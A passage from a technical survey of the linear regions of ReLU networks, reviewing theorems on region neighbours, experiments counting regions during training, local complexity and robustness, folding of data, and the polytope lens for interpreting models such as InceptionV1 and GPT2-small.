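The boundary is itself divided into p pieces by q crossings, in a space with one dimension fewer. If the theorem already holds in that dimension, the pieces have at most 2(d − 1) neighbours each on average, so q is at most (d − 1)p. The neuron therefore adds at most

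p + (d − 1)p = dp

walls, which is at most d for each new region. If the network without this neuron has at most d walls per region, so does the full network. Each wall counts for two regions, which gives the average of 2d. In the four-neuron network, the boundary of g₂ has three pieces and two crossings. Adding g₂ raises the number of regions from 7 to 10 and the number of walls from 9 to 14.

By the same argument, cells of any dimension k have at most 2k faces on average. Gaines and Bi also prove that each neuron added to the last layer, or to a new layer after it, raises the average number of neighbours per region. For a single layer, this average approaches 2d as the layer grows. Every region has at least d neighbours, or at least as many as there are first-layer neurons if that number is smaller.

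*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (Fan and colleagues, 2024) also bounds the average number of faces per region. According to Gaines and Bi, its bounds hold only in the limit of large networks and need extra assumptions, such as zero biases or a first weight matrix of low rank. The newer theorem has neither restriction. Both results bound only the average, so an individual region can still have many faces, up to one per neuron.

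Gaines and Bi also bound the number of walls one must cross to get between any two regions. Each layer of m neurons splits every piece of a straight path into at most m + 1 parts, so (m + 1)^ℓ crossings are enough for ℓ layers, however many inputs the network has. For the four-neuron network this bound is 9, and the regions furthest apart are four crossings apart.

### Trained networks, region by region

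To test the theorems, Gaines and Bi trained small networks to separate three clusters of random points. The networks had two to five inputs and one to four hidden layers of 4, 8 or 16 neurons. For most combinations of these sizes, they trained five networks, each on newly generated data. They then listed every region of each network. The largest searches took up to twelve hours on 32 processors.

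The table gives the averages and standard deviations of their results for four inputs. The last column, which is not theirs, applies the one-layer formula to the same total number of neurons.

| Hidden layers | Total neurons | Regions | Average neighbours | Regions of a single layer of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 4 | 16 | 4.00 | 16 |
| 2 of 4 | 8 | 73 ± 23 | 5.21 | 163 |
| 3 of 4 | 12 | 228 ± 42 | 5.85 | 794 |
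| 4 of 4 | 16 | 448 ± 119 | 6.17 | 2,517 |
| 1 of 8 | 8 | 163 | 6.28 | 163 |
| 2 of 8 | 16 | 2,245 ± 630 | 7.25 | 2,517 |
| 3 of 8 | 24 | 9,341 ± 3,326 | 7.47 | 12,951 |
| 4 of 8 | 32 | 35,767 ± 9,494 | 7.70 | 41,449 |
| 1 of 16 | 16 | 2,517 | 7.32 | 2,517 |
| 2 of 16 | 32 | 42,243 ± 8,608 | 7.72 | 41,449 |
| 3 of 16 | 48 | 223,000 ± 72,000 | 7.82 | 213,053 |
| 4 of 16 | 64 | 624,000 ± 96,000 | 7.85 | 679,121 |

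The average number of neighbours stays below the limit of 8 and comes close to it in the larger networks. Most regions have slightly fewer than 8 neighbours, and a few have many more.

Gaines and Bi discuss how the number of regions grows with width and depth, but they do not compare networks with equal numbers of neurons. Regrouping their results by total neurons allows this comparison for networks of 16. One layer of 16 has 2,517 regions, two layers of 8 have about 2,245, and four layers of 4 have about 448. The difference between one layer and two is well within the variation between networks, but four narrow layers clearly have fewer regions. The pattern is similar with other numbers of inputs. With three inputs, for example, the counts are 697, about 710 and about 291.

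These networks could have had far more regions. Serra and colleagues' upper bound is 26,569 regions for two layers of 8 neurons and 16,645 for four layers of 4. The folding construction produces at least 2,608 regions with two layers of 8. The trained networks with 16 neurons per layer have about as many regions as a single layer of the same total size, which matches Hanin and Rolnick's estimate for random weights. Those with four neurons per layer have fewer regions than the equivalent single layer, and the gap grows as layers are added. Such narrow layers collapse more of the regions' images, so later layers have less to cut.

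The single-layer results also provide a check on the program, because the exact number of regions is known. With 16 neurons and three inputs there are 697, but the five searches averaged 696.8, so one of them apparently missed a region. The estimated distances between regions are less reliable. A single layer of 16 neurons never requires more than 16 crossings, but Gaines and Bi's estimate for four inputs, the midpoint between a lower and an upper bound, is 22.5. Even so, the estimates support the claim that distance hardly depends on the number of inputs. For four layers of 16 neurons, where the theoretical limit is 83,521 crossings, the estimate falls from about 81 with two inputs to 71 with five, while the number of regions rises from about 2,100 to 5 million.

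### Regions that hold training data

Gaines and Bi then looked at where real training data lies. They used a network that predicts Californian house prices from eight inputs, and the final layers of two image classifiers, which receive 5 and 10 numbers from the layers before them. They could list every region only for the smaller classifier, which was trained on MNIST. For the other two networks they stopped after 8 million regions. They then found the regions containing 10,000 training points and added any that the search had missed.

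In all three networks, regions that hold training data tend to have more than 2d neighbours, and so more walls than the average region. In the MNIST classifier, this tendency strengthened during training. Gaines and Bi do not establish the cause. Region size may contribute, since any point, data or not, is more likely to fall in a large region than in a small one. Placing random points in the same networks would help separate this effect from an effect of the data. For the two networks with incomplete lists, the comparison also depends on which 8 million regions the search reached first.

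In the two classifiers, regions with data extend to infinity more often than regions overall, but in the house-price network they do so less often. Gaines and Bi suggest that a classifier needs most of its boundaries between the classes, which leaves much of the data in the outer regions, while a network that predicts a number must bend around the data.

### From small networks to large ones

The limit of 2d neighbours holds for networks of every size, so it does not depend on these experiments. The region counts are harder to extend to larger networks. In a network with 784 inputs, a first layer of 64 neurons in general position makes 2⁶⁴ regions. Listing them would take more than 80 million years at about 6,800 regions per second, the speed Hyperlyve reached on its largest example.

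Small networks also differ from large ones in shape. Most of the small networks Gaines and Bi searched have more neurons in each layer than inputs, whereas an image classifier may have hundreds of inputs and narrower layers. The ratio of neurons per layer to inputs affects how the region counts of deep and shallow networks compare. In their results, four layers of 4 neurons have about 64 per cent as many regions as one layer of 16 when there are two inputs, but only 18 per cent as many when there are four.

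Even when a network has too many regions to list, they can be computed exactly on a two-dimensional slice of input space, but the slice doesn't show their full shape. On the slice, the network behaves like one with two inputs, so for almost any choice of slice the pieces have at most four sides on average, whether the network has three inputs or a thousand. The number of sides therefore gives almost no information about how many walls the regions have in the full input space.

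## What measurements of trained networks show

Training usually changes the number of regions by only a small factor and leaves it far below the maximum possible for the network's depth. The positions of the regions can change much more. In several experiments, boundaries first gathered near the training data and later moved away from it. The number of regions also does not reliably show how complicated a trained network's function is, because neighbouring regions can have almost the same formula.

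### Counts on lines and planes

In 2019, Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks of several shapes on MNIST until they classified 95 to 98 per cent of test images correctly. During training they counted the regions on lines through the origin and a randomly chosen training image. Each network started with about one region per neuron. The count fell slightly early in training and then recovered. After 20 epochs (passes through the training data) it was still within a small factor of the number of neurons. On planes through the origin and two training images, a network of N neurons started with about N²/2 regions, or 1,800 for three layers of 20 neurons, and the count again fell and then recovered.

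Hanin and Rolnick also measured the distance to the nearest boundary from 10,000 random points whose pixels had the same means and variances as MNIST images. The average stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. It rose quickly and then fell slowly, so the regions around these points expanded before they shrank. Hanin and Rolnick speculate that a network first learns general patterns and later fits individual images.

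The choice of line affects what the counts measure. The initial biases had a standard deviation of only 0.001. Along a line through the origin, a first-layer preactivation changes at a rate with a standard deviation of √(2/784), or about 0.05. Half of the first-layer neurons therefore switch within 0.02 of the origin, while a digit with pixel values from 0 to 1 is typically about 9 away. Before training, most regions on such a line are close to an all-black image and far from any digit. The distance measurements avoid this problem because they start from points that resemble the data.

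### Memorising random labels

To test whether a harder task produces more regions, Hanin and Rolnick replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones, which a network can fit only by memorising them. In a network with three layers of 32 neurons, more random labels led to slightly more regions on a line, but the count stayed close to the expected 96.

They then trained networks of the same shape to memorise random points in the plane with random labels. These networks started with about 4,608 regions. The count rose a little as the networks memorised more points, except in the hardest case, where training essentially failed. Changing the learning rate made little difference.

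In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with three layers of 32 neurons and found a much larger effect. They counted every region inside the square where both inputs run from −1 to 1. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Random points | Before training | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs | 10,000 epochs | 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
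| 200 | 1,151 | 1,219 | 1,784 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 1,511 | 2,730 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,457 | 1,360 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 289 | 97 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 41 | 44 | 68 | 41 |

The region count was lower after ten epochs than at the start for every number of points, which matches the early dip on MNIST. It then rose for small sets of points and fell sharply for large ones. Qi and colleagues conclude that a network can use fewer regions as its task becomes more complex, although its theoretical maximum stays the same.

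The collapse is not explained by the extra weight updates that each epoch contains when there are more points. With batches of 32 points, 50,000 epochs on 200 points take about 350,000 updates and leave 2,436 regions, while about 313,000 updates on 10,000 points leave 44. A likelier explanation is that the network failed to learn the labels. It has only about 2,250 weights and biases, too few to memorise 10,000 random labels, and a nearly constant output is a reasonable response to such labels. Qi and colleagues' pictures for 10,000 points also show no useful boundary between the classes. The collapse may therefore reflect failed training rather than a general response to difficulty.

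With 5,000 points, Hanin and Rolnick saw a small increase in the number of regions, while Qi and colleagues found that 61 per cent of the regions had disappeared after 10,000 epochs. The two groups used different batch sizes and counted over different areas. When Qi and colleagues replaced Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, with plain stochastic gradient descent, the share of regions lost fell to 16 per cent, leaving 962, though they still describe this as a collapse.

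The effect was weaker with three inputs, at least over the 100 epochs that Qi and colleagues report. With 100,000 random points, a network with three layers of 32 neurons fell from 12,657 regions to 6,163. With 10,000 points, the same network kept almost all of its regions, and a network with three layers of 16 neurons rose from 868 to 1,281.

### Boundaries that approach the data and then leave

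Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, measured how many boundaries pass close to individual inputs. Their measure, which they call local complexity, works as follows:

1. Choose P random directions at right angles to one another, and mark the two points at distance r from the input x along each. The usual settings are P = 25 and r = 0.005.
2. Pass these 2P points through the network.
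3. In each layer, count the neurons whose preactivation is positive at some of the points and negative at others.

The marked points are the corners of a small convex shape around x. In the first layer, the count is exactly the number of neuron boundaries that cut this shape. In later layers, the count is an approximation, because earlier layers can bend the shape. Suppose the first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and a later neuron has the preactivation |x| − 0.5. Around x = 0 with r = 1, the marked points are −1 and 1. The neuron is on at both, so the count is zero, although the neuron switches at −0.5 and 0.5.

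The result also depends on the radius and the directions. At the input (2, 1) of the four-neuron network, the nearest boundary is about 0.35 away. With r = 0.4 and directions along the axes, no neuron changes sign between the marked points. Using diagonal directions with the same radius detects one boundary, as does using the axes with r = 0.6. Humayun and colleagues average over many inputs, which reduces the effect of any one choice of directions. In a convolutional network, they found that the shapes stayed nearly undistorted for radii up to 0.014, while at larger radii the distortion grew almost exponentially with depth. Even an exact count of boundaries would not give the number of regions, which also depends on how the boundaries cross.

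Using this measure, Humayun and colleagues describe three phases of training. Local complexity around the data first falls, then rises until the network fits its training examples, and later falls again. In a network with four layers of 200 neurons and 1,000 MNIST training images, the last phase began after about 10,000 updates. Exact drawings of a plane through three training images show that many region boundaries had gathered along the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, leaving larger regions around the images.

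At about the same time, the network began to resist adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. Humayun and colleagues call this delayed robustness and compare it with "grokking", in which a network starts to classify new data correctly long after it has fitted the training data. A larger convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same delay. Its accuracy on adversarial examples began to improve after about 10,000 updates and almost matched its ordinary accuracy after 200,000.

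The first two phases fit the dip and recovery that Hanin and Rolnick saw. Their MNIST networks may have been trained too briefly to show the third. They were trained for 20 epochs on 60,000 images, or about 9,400 updates, whereas the network trained on 1,000 images went through its data about 2,000 times before the late decline began. The total number of regions also need not fall in the third phase, because boundaries can move away from the data without disappearing.

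Wider and deeper networks reached the last phase sooner, and larger training sets with random labels delayed it. With batch normalisation, local complexity around the data stayed higher and the late gain in robustness did not appear. On ImageNet, a large image collection, local complexity kept rising throughout training in a network with batch normalisation. The "always" in the paper's title is therefore too strong.

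It is also unclear whether the movement of the boundaries causes the robustness. The boundaries move away before robustness improves, and the two changes tend to appear or disappear together, but each of these interventions also changes other things about the network. Humayun and colleagues do not have a theory of why the boundaries move away so late.

### A theory of local density

Patel and Montúfar offer a partial explanation. They define their own measure of local complexity, the expected density of boundaries near the data when the biases are noisy, and prove three kinds of bounds on it.

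- **Dimension.** If each layer's output varies in only a few independent directions around a typical input, local complexity is limited. The bound grows with the square root of the number of directions, added up over the layers.
- **Sensitivity.** Low local complexity limits the average length of the output's gradient near the data, provided the later layers do not stretch distances too much.
- **Weights.** Local complexity is at most a constant times a power of the smallest overall weight size with which the network can compute its function. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, could therefore reduce it.

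The second bound is linked to robustness because a small change to the input cannot alter the output much where the output is nearly flat. For a network with one input, Patel and Montúfar prove that a small enough average gradient rules out adversarial examples near a confidently classified point.

They also repeated the experiment with four layers of 200 neurons and 1,000 MNIST images, starting from weights twice as large as under He initialisation. Late in training, local complexity and the average gradient both dropped while robustness rose. The theory does not predict when this happens. The stretching by later layers can change during training, and Patel and Montúfar report cases where local complexity and sensitivity are related in more complicated ways. They also found that stronger weight decay typically lowered local complexity, but in Humayun and colleagues' experiments it sometimes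 hastened and sometimes delayed the late movement of boundaries.

The noise makes local complexity depend on how a network represents its function. For a single neuron with preactivation wx, bias noise with a standard deviation of 1 moves the boundary away from zero by a typical distance of 1/w. The density of boundaries at x = 1 is about 0.24 for w = 1 but 0.013 for w = 3. Tripling w and dividing the outgoing weight by three therefore lowers the local complexity 18-fold, although it changes neither the function nor the true boundary.

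### Networks trained without labels

Self-supervised methods train a network on unlabelled images, typically by making its outputs similar for altered copies of the same image. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) compares such networks with supervised ones by counting regions on a plane through three images from different classes. After 100 epochs on MNIST, a supervised classifier had 12,817 regions and an accuracy of 88.0 per cent. A network trained with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that also pushes apart the outputs for different images, had 4,297 regions and an accuracy of 83.5 per cent.

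Muthivhi and van Zyl call these accuracies comparable, but the gap between them could account for part of the difference in the number of regions. They also report on a network that used labels to group images of the same class, which had about 7,200 regions when its accuracy was close to SimCLR's. The self-supervised SimCLR network still had about 40 per cent fewer.

Methods that produced more regions were not always more accurate. MoCo, which also pushes different images apart, produced twice as many regions as SimCLR on MNIST but reached only 66.4 per cent accuracy. On FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, a supervised network trained on triplets of images had about half as many regions as the classifier but was more accurate.

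A very low region count can, however, be a sign of collapse, in which a network gives every image the same output. Muthivhi and van Zyl removed a component that prevents collapse in SimSiam, a self-supervised method. Within about 150 updates, only 5 per cent of the initial regions remained. The spread of the outputs, the usual warning sign, began to shrink only after about 400 updates.

### Removing regions on purpose

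Engineers sometimes place a trained network inside a larger optimisation problem, where a solver has to decide whether each neuron is on or off. Every region is one possible combination of these decisions. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, therefore reduce the number of regions after training. Their method uses a large sample of inputs and has three steps:

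1. Find neurons that are off for at least 90 per cent of the sample. If a limited change of bias would keep such a neuron off throughout the sample, make the change and delete the neuron.
2. Merge neurons in the same layer whose outputs are nearly proportional and that are almost always on together.
3. Find neurons that are on for at least 90 per cent of the sample, and shift their biases in the same way so that they stay on.

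After each change, the method adjusts the biases of the next layer to cancel the average error. In an example network with random weights, the three steps reduced the number of regions from 107 to 75, then 65, then 44. The smaller network's outputs explained 99.8 per cent of the variance in the original outputs, so more than half of the regions had contributed almost nothing to the function.

Plate and colleagues also applied the method to three trained networks in a model for planning the production of sustainable aviation fuel. This cut the solver's time by 40 to 50 per cent, with solutions within 1 per cent of the original. The method deletes neurons as well as regions, so the speedup is not due to the lower region count alone.

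### Keeping exponentially many regions

Milkert and colleagues wanted more regions, and they argue that gradient descent has trouble creating them. If a neuron's preactivation is positive on the whole input range, it stays positive after a tiny change to the neuron's weights. The number of regions stays the same, so the gradient contains no information about how to increase it.

An experiment by Qi and colleagues is consistent with this difficulty. They trained networks with three layers of equal width to reproduce functions of one input with a known number of straight pieces. For 16 pieces, the smallest networks that succeeded had 144 neurons, although the theoretical limit on pieces rules out only networks with fewer than five neurons. For 24 pieces, even 192 neurons were not enough.

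The networks of Milkert and colleagues, in which each layer computes a triangle, start with 2^d regions for d layers. During a first stage of training, gradient descent adjusts only the positions of the triangles' peaks, so all the regions survive. One extra neuron per layer adds up the triangle waves, with heights that shrink from layer to layer so that the result approaches a smooth curve. In a known special case, all the peaks are at 1/2 and the output is

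x − T(x)/4 − T(T(x))/16 − …,

where T is the tent map. Each further term brings this closer to x². In a second stage, all the weights can change freely.

With five layers of four neurons, the best of 30 networks approximated x³ with a mean squared error about 270 times smaller than that of the best network that started from ordinary random weights. Starting with many regions but skipping the first stage gave a 28-fold improvement. About half of the networks with ordinary starting weights failed completely because all the neurons in some layer were off.

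Only part of these gains comes from the number of regions. The construction also prevents such dead layers and favours smooth convex curves, which suits the test functions. When Milkert and colleagues left the heights of the waves free during the first stage, the networks had just as many regions but twice the error on x³. They also used the construction in the final layers of an image classifier and retrained those layers on ImageNet. The classifier learned faster at first than the ordinary version but ended with about the same accuracy.

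### Many regions, almost one function

*Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders et al., 2022) tested whether more regions mean a more complicated function. It compared the number of regions along a straight path with the absolute deviation, which is the area between the network's output along that path and the straight line joining the output's values at the two ends.

Four functions on the interval from 0 to 1 show how much the two measures can disagree. The last two use the formula for x² above, the third with one tent term and the fourth with ten.

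| Function | Pieces | Absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One tent | 2 | 0.500 |
| Ten tents in a row | 1,024 | 0.500 |
| x² with one tent term | 2 | 0.125 |
| x² with ten tent terms | 1,024 | 0.167 |

Although both functions have 1,024 pieces, the slope changes by 2,048 at each breakpoint in the ten composed tents and by about 0.002 in the approximation to x². Absolute deviation also misses some differences, since it is the same for one tent as for ten. It also doubles when the output weights double, even though the predicted classes stay the same.

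Gamba and colleagues measured the number of regions and the absolute deviation in two convolutional architectures, VGG8 and ResNet18. For each of 1,024 training images, they connected shifted copies of the image to form a closed path, and their program stepped along the path from one region boundary to the next. Across the paths, the correlation between the two quantities never exceeded 0.27 and was sometimes slightly negative.

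They also trained ResNet18 networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent random labels. The number of regions grew steadily with width. Test error and absolute deviation both rose to a peak at the width where the network first fitted every training label, then fell. Beyond the peak, wider networks had more regions but computed a function closer to a straight line along the paths, so the linear functions on neighbouring regions must have become more alike.

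Random labels provide the clearest comparison between the studies, because several groups tested them.

| Study | Network | What was counted | Effect of more random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanin and Rolnick | Three layers of 32, MNIST | Regions on lines through the origin | Slight rise |
| Humayun and colleagues | Fully connected, MNIST | Boundaries near data points | Longer rise before the late fall |
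| Qi and colleagues | Three layers of 32, points in the plane | All regions in a square | Above the starting count up to 2,000 points, far below it from 5,000 |
| Gamba and colleagues | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Regions on paths near images | Rise |
| Gamba and colleagues | VGG8, CIFAR-10 | Regions on paths near images | Fall |

Some of these differences may come from the choice of slice, radius or definition, but those between the last two rows cannot, because Gamba and colleagues used the same images, paths and counting program for both networks. In VGG8, almost every path crossed fewer regions after training with random labels than after training with correct ones, while in ResNet18 most paths crossed more. Absolute deviation was higher with random labels on nearly every path in both networks.

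## How layers separate classes of data, and whether regions carry meaning

The output layer of a classifier can only divide the last feature space with hyperplanes. The hidden layers therefore have to move the data until hyperplanes can separate the classes, and only the parts of input space that contain data matter for this.

In the XOR problem, the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) belong to class A, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) to class B. No straight line separates the classes, because both pairs have the same midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). An affine function that is positive at both B points is also positive at the midpoint, so it cannot be negative at both A points. Weights and biases alone do not help, because an affine map preserves midpoints. Keup and Helias (2022) point out in *Origami in N dimensions* that only the ReLU step can make classes easier to separate.

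Suppose the first layer computes h₁ = ReLU(x − y) and h₂ = ReLU(y − x), and a single second-layer neuron adds the two.

| Input | Class | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | A | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | A | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | B | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | B | (0, 1) | 1 |

The first layer's preactivations always sum to zero, so its weights flatten the plane onto a line. Both A points land at the centre of this line, with one B point on either side. ReLU then folds the line into a right angle, with A at the corner and one B point on each arm, so the boundary h₁ + h₂ = 0.5 separates the classes. Biases would shift the fold along the line. The second layer maps the two B points to a single point as well, and a threshold of 0.5 then separates A from B.

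### Folding into unused dimensions

Keup and Helias compare a ReLU neuron to a hammer that always strikes the data from outside and flattens everything on the side where the neuron is off. So to move a point in the middle of the data, a neuron must also move all the points further out in the same direction.

If the data fill every dimension of the layer, the ReLU maps distinct points to the same point. But if the data lie on a flat sheet in a space with more dimensions, and a hyperplane meets the sheet at a slant, the ReLU pushes the part on one side into an unused dimension. This creases the sheet but keeps its points distinct. Another hyperplane can then separate the points near the crease from the rest, although they used to lie in the middle of the data.

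Keup and Helias illustrate this with an "egg", a disc of one class surrounded by a ring of another. Three neurons fold the plane in three-dimensional space so that a single flat cut correctly identifies every inner point and 96.8 per cent of the outer ones. The cut is a rounded triangle in input space, and more neurons would give it more sides. For an egg in N dimensions, N + 1 neurons are enough to solve the problem approximately. This fits the theorem that a boundary can be closed only if some layer has more neurons than the network has inputs.

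Keup and Helias also solved the egg problem with seven layers of only two neurons each. Each layer cuts one slice off the ring and moves it aside. By the same theorem, the boundary of such a narrow network cannot close around the disc, but the gap does little harm if few data points lie in it. They argue that this method needs far too many layers to matter much in practice, but they do not prove it.

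### A test on poker hands

Keup and Helias used about a million poker hands to look for folding in a trained network. The ten inputs give the suit and rank of five cards, and the ten classes are the types of hand, such as a pair or a straight. A linear classifier does little better than chance on this task. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons classified the training hands perfectly, except for flushes, straight flushes and royal flushes, which depend on suits.

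If a neuron makes a useful fold, one class should lie near the crease while another lies on both sides of it. The neuron's preactivations for the outer class should have two peaks with a dip near zero. These dips were larger in the trained networks than in random layers. Silencing ten neurons with large dips reduced accuracy considerably, while silencing ten with small dips had little effect.

This supports the folding account, but card ranks and suits take only whole-number values, which can create several peaks without any folding. Keup and Helias also expected neurons that make useful folds to meet the data at a characteristic range of angles, but neurons with large dips and those with small dips did not differ in their angles.

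### When merging loses information

In the XOR example, merging the two A points removed a difference that was irrelevant to the class. If the two points had belonged to different classes, no later layer could have separated them.

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) measures such losses in bits. It uses mutual information, written I, which is the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let Y be the class of an input, T the output of a layer, and Π the activation pattern up to and including that layer. Then

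I(Y; T) = I(Y; Π) + I(Y; T | Π) − I(Y; Π | T).

The first term on the right is the information that the region alone gives about the class. The next is the information that the position of the output adds once the region is known. The last is the information an observer loses by seeing the output but not the region. This loss is positive exactly when the images of different regions overlap and have different mixtures of classes where they overlap.

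A network can compute |x| by adding ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) in a second layer. If the data has two equally likely classes, each consisting of one input, the class label carries one bit of information.

| Class A | Class B | Region | Position within region | Lost | Left in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The fold at zero destroys the distinction between −1 and 1 but does no harm to the other two pairs.

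The same paper estimated these quantities in 75 small networks. Some had three layers of five or seven neurons and classified MNIST digits from ten numbers per picture. In these, the region carried about 0.95 bits of information about the digit after the first layer and 2.0 bits after the third, out of a possible 3.32. The estimated total information about the digit in each layer's output stayed between 2.7 and 2.8 bits. So after the first layer, much of the information about the digit lay in positions within regions, and later layers turned part of it into differences between regions. Part of this trend is inevitable, because the region label after three layers includes the label after one, so the information it carries can never fall with depth.

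The region label can carry a lot of information about the class even when a network has not learned the classes. If every input has its own region, the region identifies the input and therefore its class. As a control, *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* trained a network with three layers of 25 neurons on randomly shuffled labels. The network's accuracy on the true labels was 15.9 per cent, close to guessing among seven classes. Its regions still carried 2.43 of the possible 2.64 bits about the true classes, because inputs of the same class lie close together and any fine enough partition will reflect this. Merging regions with nearly the same matrix lowered the information only to 2.33 bits.

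### Groups of regions as units of meaning

Interpretability researchers look for the parts of a network that correspond to recognisable features of its input. Single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Directions in feature space, which combine many neurons, often have clearer meanings. But if a network represents more features than it has neurons, the features' directions cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere with one another.

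Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) add in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that directions do not capture scale. Scaling up a layer's activations leaves their direction unchanged but can switch neurons in later layers on or off. When the researchers scaled up the activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah.

They propose groups of neighbouring activation regions as a better unit of meaning. These regions divide a hidden layer's feature space, and neurons in later layers set their boundaries. Neighbouring regions usually differ in the state of only one neuron, so the rest of the network should treat them similarly unless some weights are unusually large. The ten composed tents are an extreme exception.

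Black and colleagues derive three predictions:

- A direction with several meanings passes through several groups of regions, each with one meaning.
- Boundaries are denser between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class.
- When activations grow or shrink, the predicted class changes where they cross many boundaries.

To test the claim about single meanings, they clustered activations from InceptionV1 and from GPT2-small, a small language model. Most clusters seemed to have one meaning, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA letters or a particular emotional state. Clustering only the on/off patterns also worked, and grouped "http" with "https" in an early layer of GPT2-small. But most of the 64 directions they extracted from another layer of GPT2-small also seemed to have a single meaning, and they found similar directions in InceptionV1. The experiment therefore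 gives little reason to prefer regions to directions.

In online discussion of the paper, one reader noted that the clusters might show only that similar inputs produce similar activations, which one would expect anyway. The evidence for the proposal would be stronger and more direct if the values along a single direction with several meanings formed separate clusters, each with one meaning.

Black and colleagues measured the boundary density between two photographs by counting the neurons whose states differed and dividing by the distance between the photographs' activations. In the trained InceptionV1, the density was lower for photographs of the same class. The difference was small but almost certainly not due to chance (p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶). It was larger in layers closer to the output and absent in an untrained network.

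The scaling prediction was only partly correct. Activations scaled down towards zero crossed a dense shell of boundaries about halfway to the origin. Activations scaled up crossed few boundaries, but the predicted class still changed often, which is possible because the class can also change within a region.

### Objections to the polytope lens

A critic in the same discussion pointed out that every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights, so their existence is not evidence that they carry meaning. The question is whether they make a network easier to understand. The density experiment partly answers this objection, because the difference appeared only after training. But the shuffled-label control shows that regions can easily reflect classes that a network has not learned.

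The critic also argued that directions can be meaningful even in a nonlinear network. A nonlinear layer can turn one set of meaningful directions into another, and researchers can study how it does so.

Black and colleagues replied to an earlier comment by saying that directions and polytopes can both be meaningful. For instance, if all boundaries pass through the origin, the direction of an activation determines its region. They considered polytopes useful only for explaining what a purely linear account leaves out.

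Clustering also makes it difficult to combine meanings. If "duck" and "sunny day" are directions, adding them can represent a duck on a sunny day. Clustering instead puts each activation in one group, which may represent a mixture of features without separating them. Black and colleagues acknowledge this problem and write that they are "not sure" whether the benefits of their approach outweigh its drawbacks.

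### Explaining decisions with regions

Regions can also help explain a decision without having a meaning of their own. Woods and colleagues, who describe a region by its boundaries, also explain why a control policy did not make a different decision. They first check whether the alternative decision occurs anywhere in the input's region. If it does not, they search other activation patterns, starting with those that differ in one neuron.

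Suppose the four-neuron network raises an alarm whenever f is positive. There is no alarm at (0.2, 0.2) because f is zero throughout that region. Switching g₁ on leads to a region with alarms, which gives the explanation "because x + y is not above 1". Switching g₂ on gives "because x − y is not above 0.5". Both explanations are correct, and which one the search returns depends on which pattern it tries first.

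These explanations are exact, but they can be long, and a single inequality may involve every input variable. In the worst case, the search has to try every conceivable activation pattern. Woods and colleagues concede that the explanations are arguably not very satisfying. They suggest looking for larger regions, each made of many polytopes, in which the alternative decision never occurs, so that the search can skip them.

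Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, give up exactness and group the regions. A trained network may put almost every input in its own region, and explanations that each apply to one input are hard to compare. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a "student" network with one wide hidden layer to imitate the original network.
2. Group the student's activation patterns into a chosen number of clusters.
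3. Fit one linear model to the inputs in each cluster.

Another linear model explains why an input belongs to its cluster. The table compares the method with a single linear model and the original network on three datasets.

| Dataset | Measure | One linear model | REALM | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | Error (lower is better) | 203.5 | 142.3 | 89.5 |
| Californian house prices | Error (lower is better) | 0.830 | 0.608 | 0.515 |
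| Forest types | AUC (higher is better) | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.995 |

REALM closes roughly 45 to 70 per cent of the gap between the linear model and the network. On MNIST, some clusters correspond to handwriting styles, such as strongly slanted digits and thin upright digits.

Cheng and colleagues also replaced each cluster's linear model with the average answer for that cluster. Predictions became worse on all six datasets, so an input's position within its cluster also matters. The house-price dataset needed 150 clusters, and the model that explains cluster membership was much less accurate there than on the other datasets. The clusters come from the student, so the explanations describe an imitation of the original network.

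### Smooth activations and language models

Exact regions require an activation function made of straight pieces. Many language models use smooth functions instead. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. GELU turns 2 into 1.95 and −2 into −0.05, close to ReLU's 2 and 0, but it turns 0.5 into 0.35. With GELU, the zeros and ones in the D matrices become numbers that vary continuously with the input, so the network is generally not exactly affine on any region.

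Black and colleagues suggest "soft" polytopes for networks with smooth activation functions. Their on/off patterns for GPT2-small record only the signs of preactivations, and the model is not affine on the regions these patterns define. The idea of folding is easier to extend to these networks. According to Keup and Helias, a smooth activation function bends the data instead of creasing it, which exposes an inner class in much the same way as a fold.

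Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, have other nonlinear parts. Their attention layers multiply activations by one another. LayerNorm, a step in GPT-2 and many other models, subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides the result by their standard deviation, so it sends a vector v and its double 2v to almost the same point. *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic* argues from this that the scaling problem does not arise in GPT-2. But the problem can still arise when another feature u is present, because u + v and u + 2v generally point in different directions even after LayerNorm, and a change in the strength of v can therefore switch neurons on or off.

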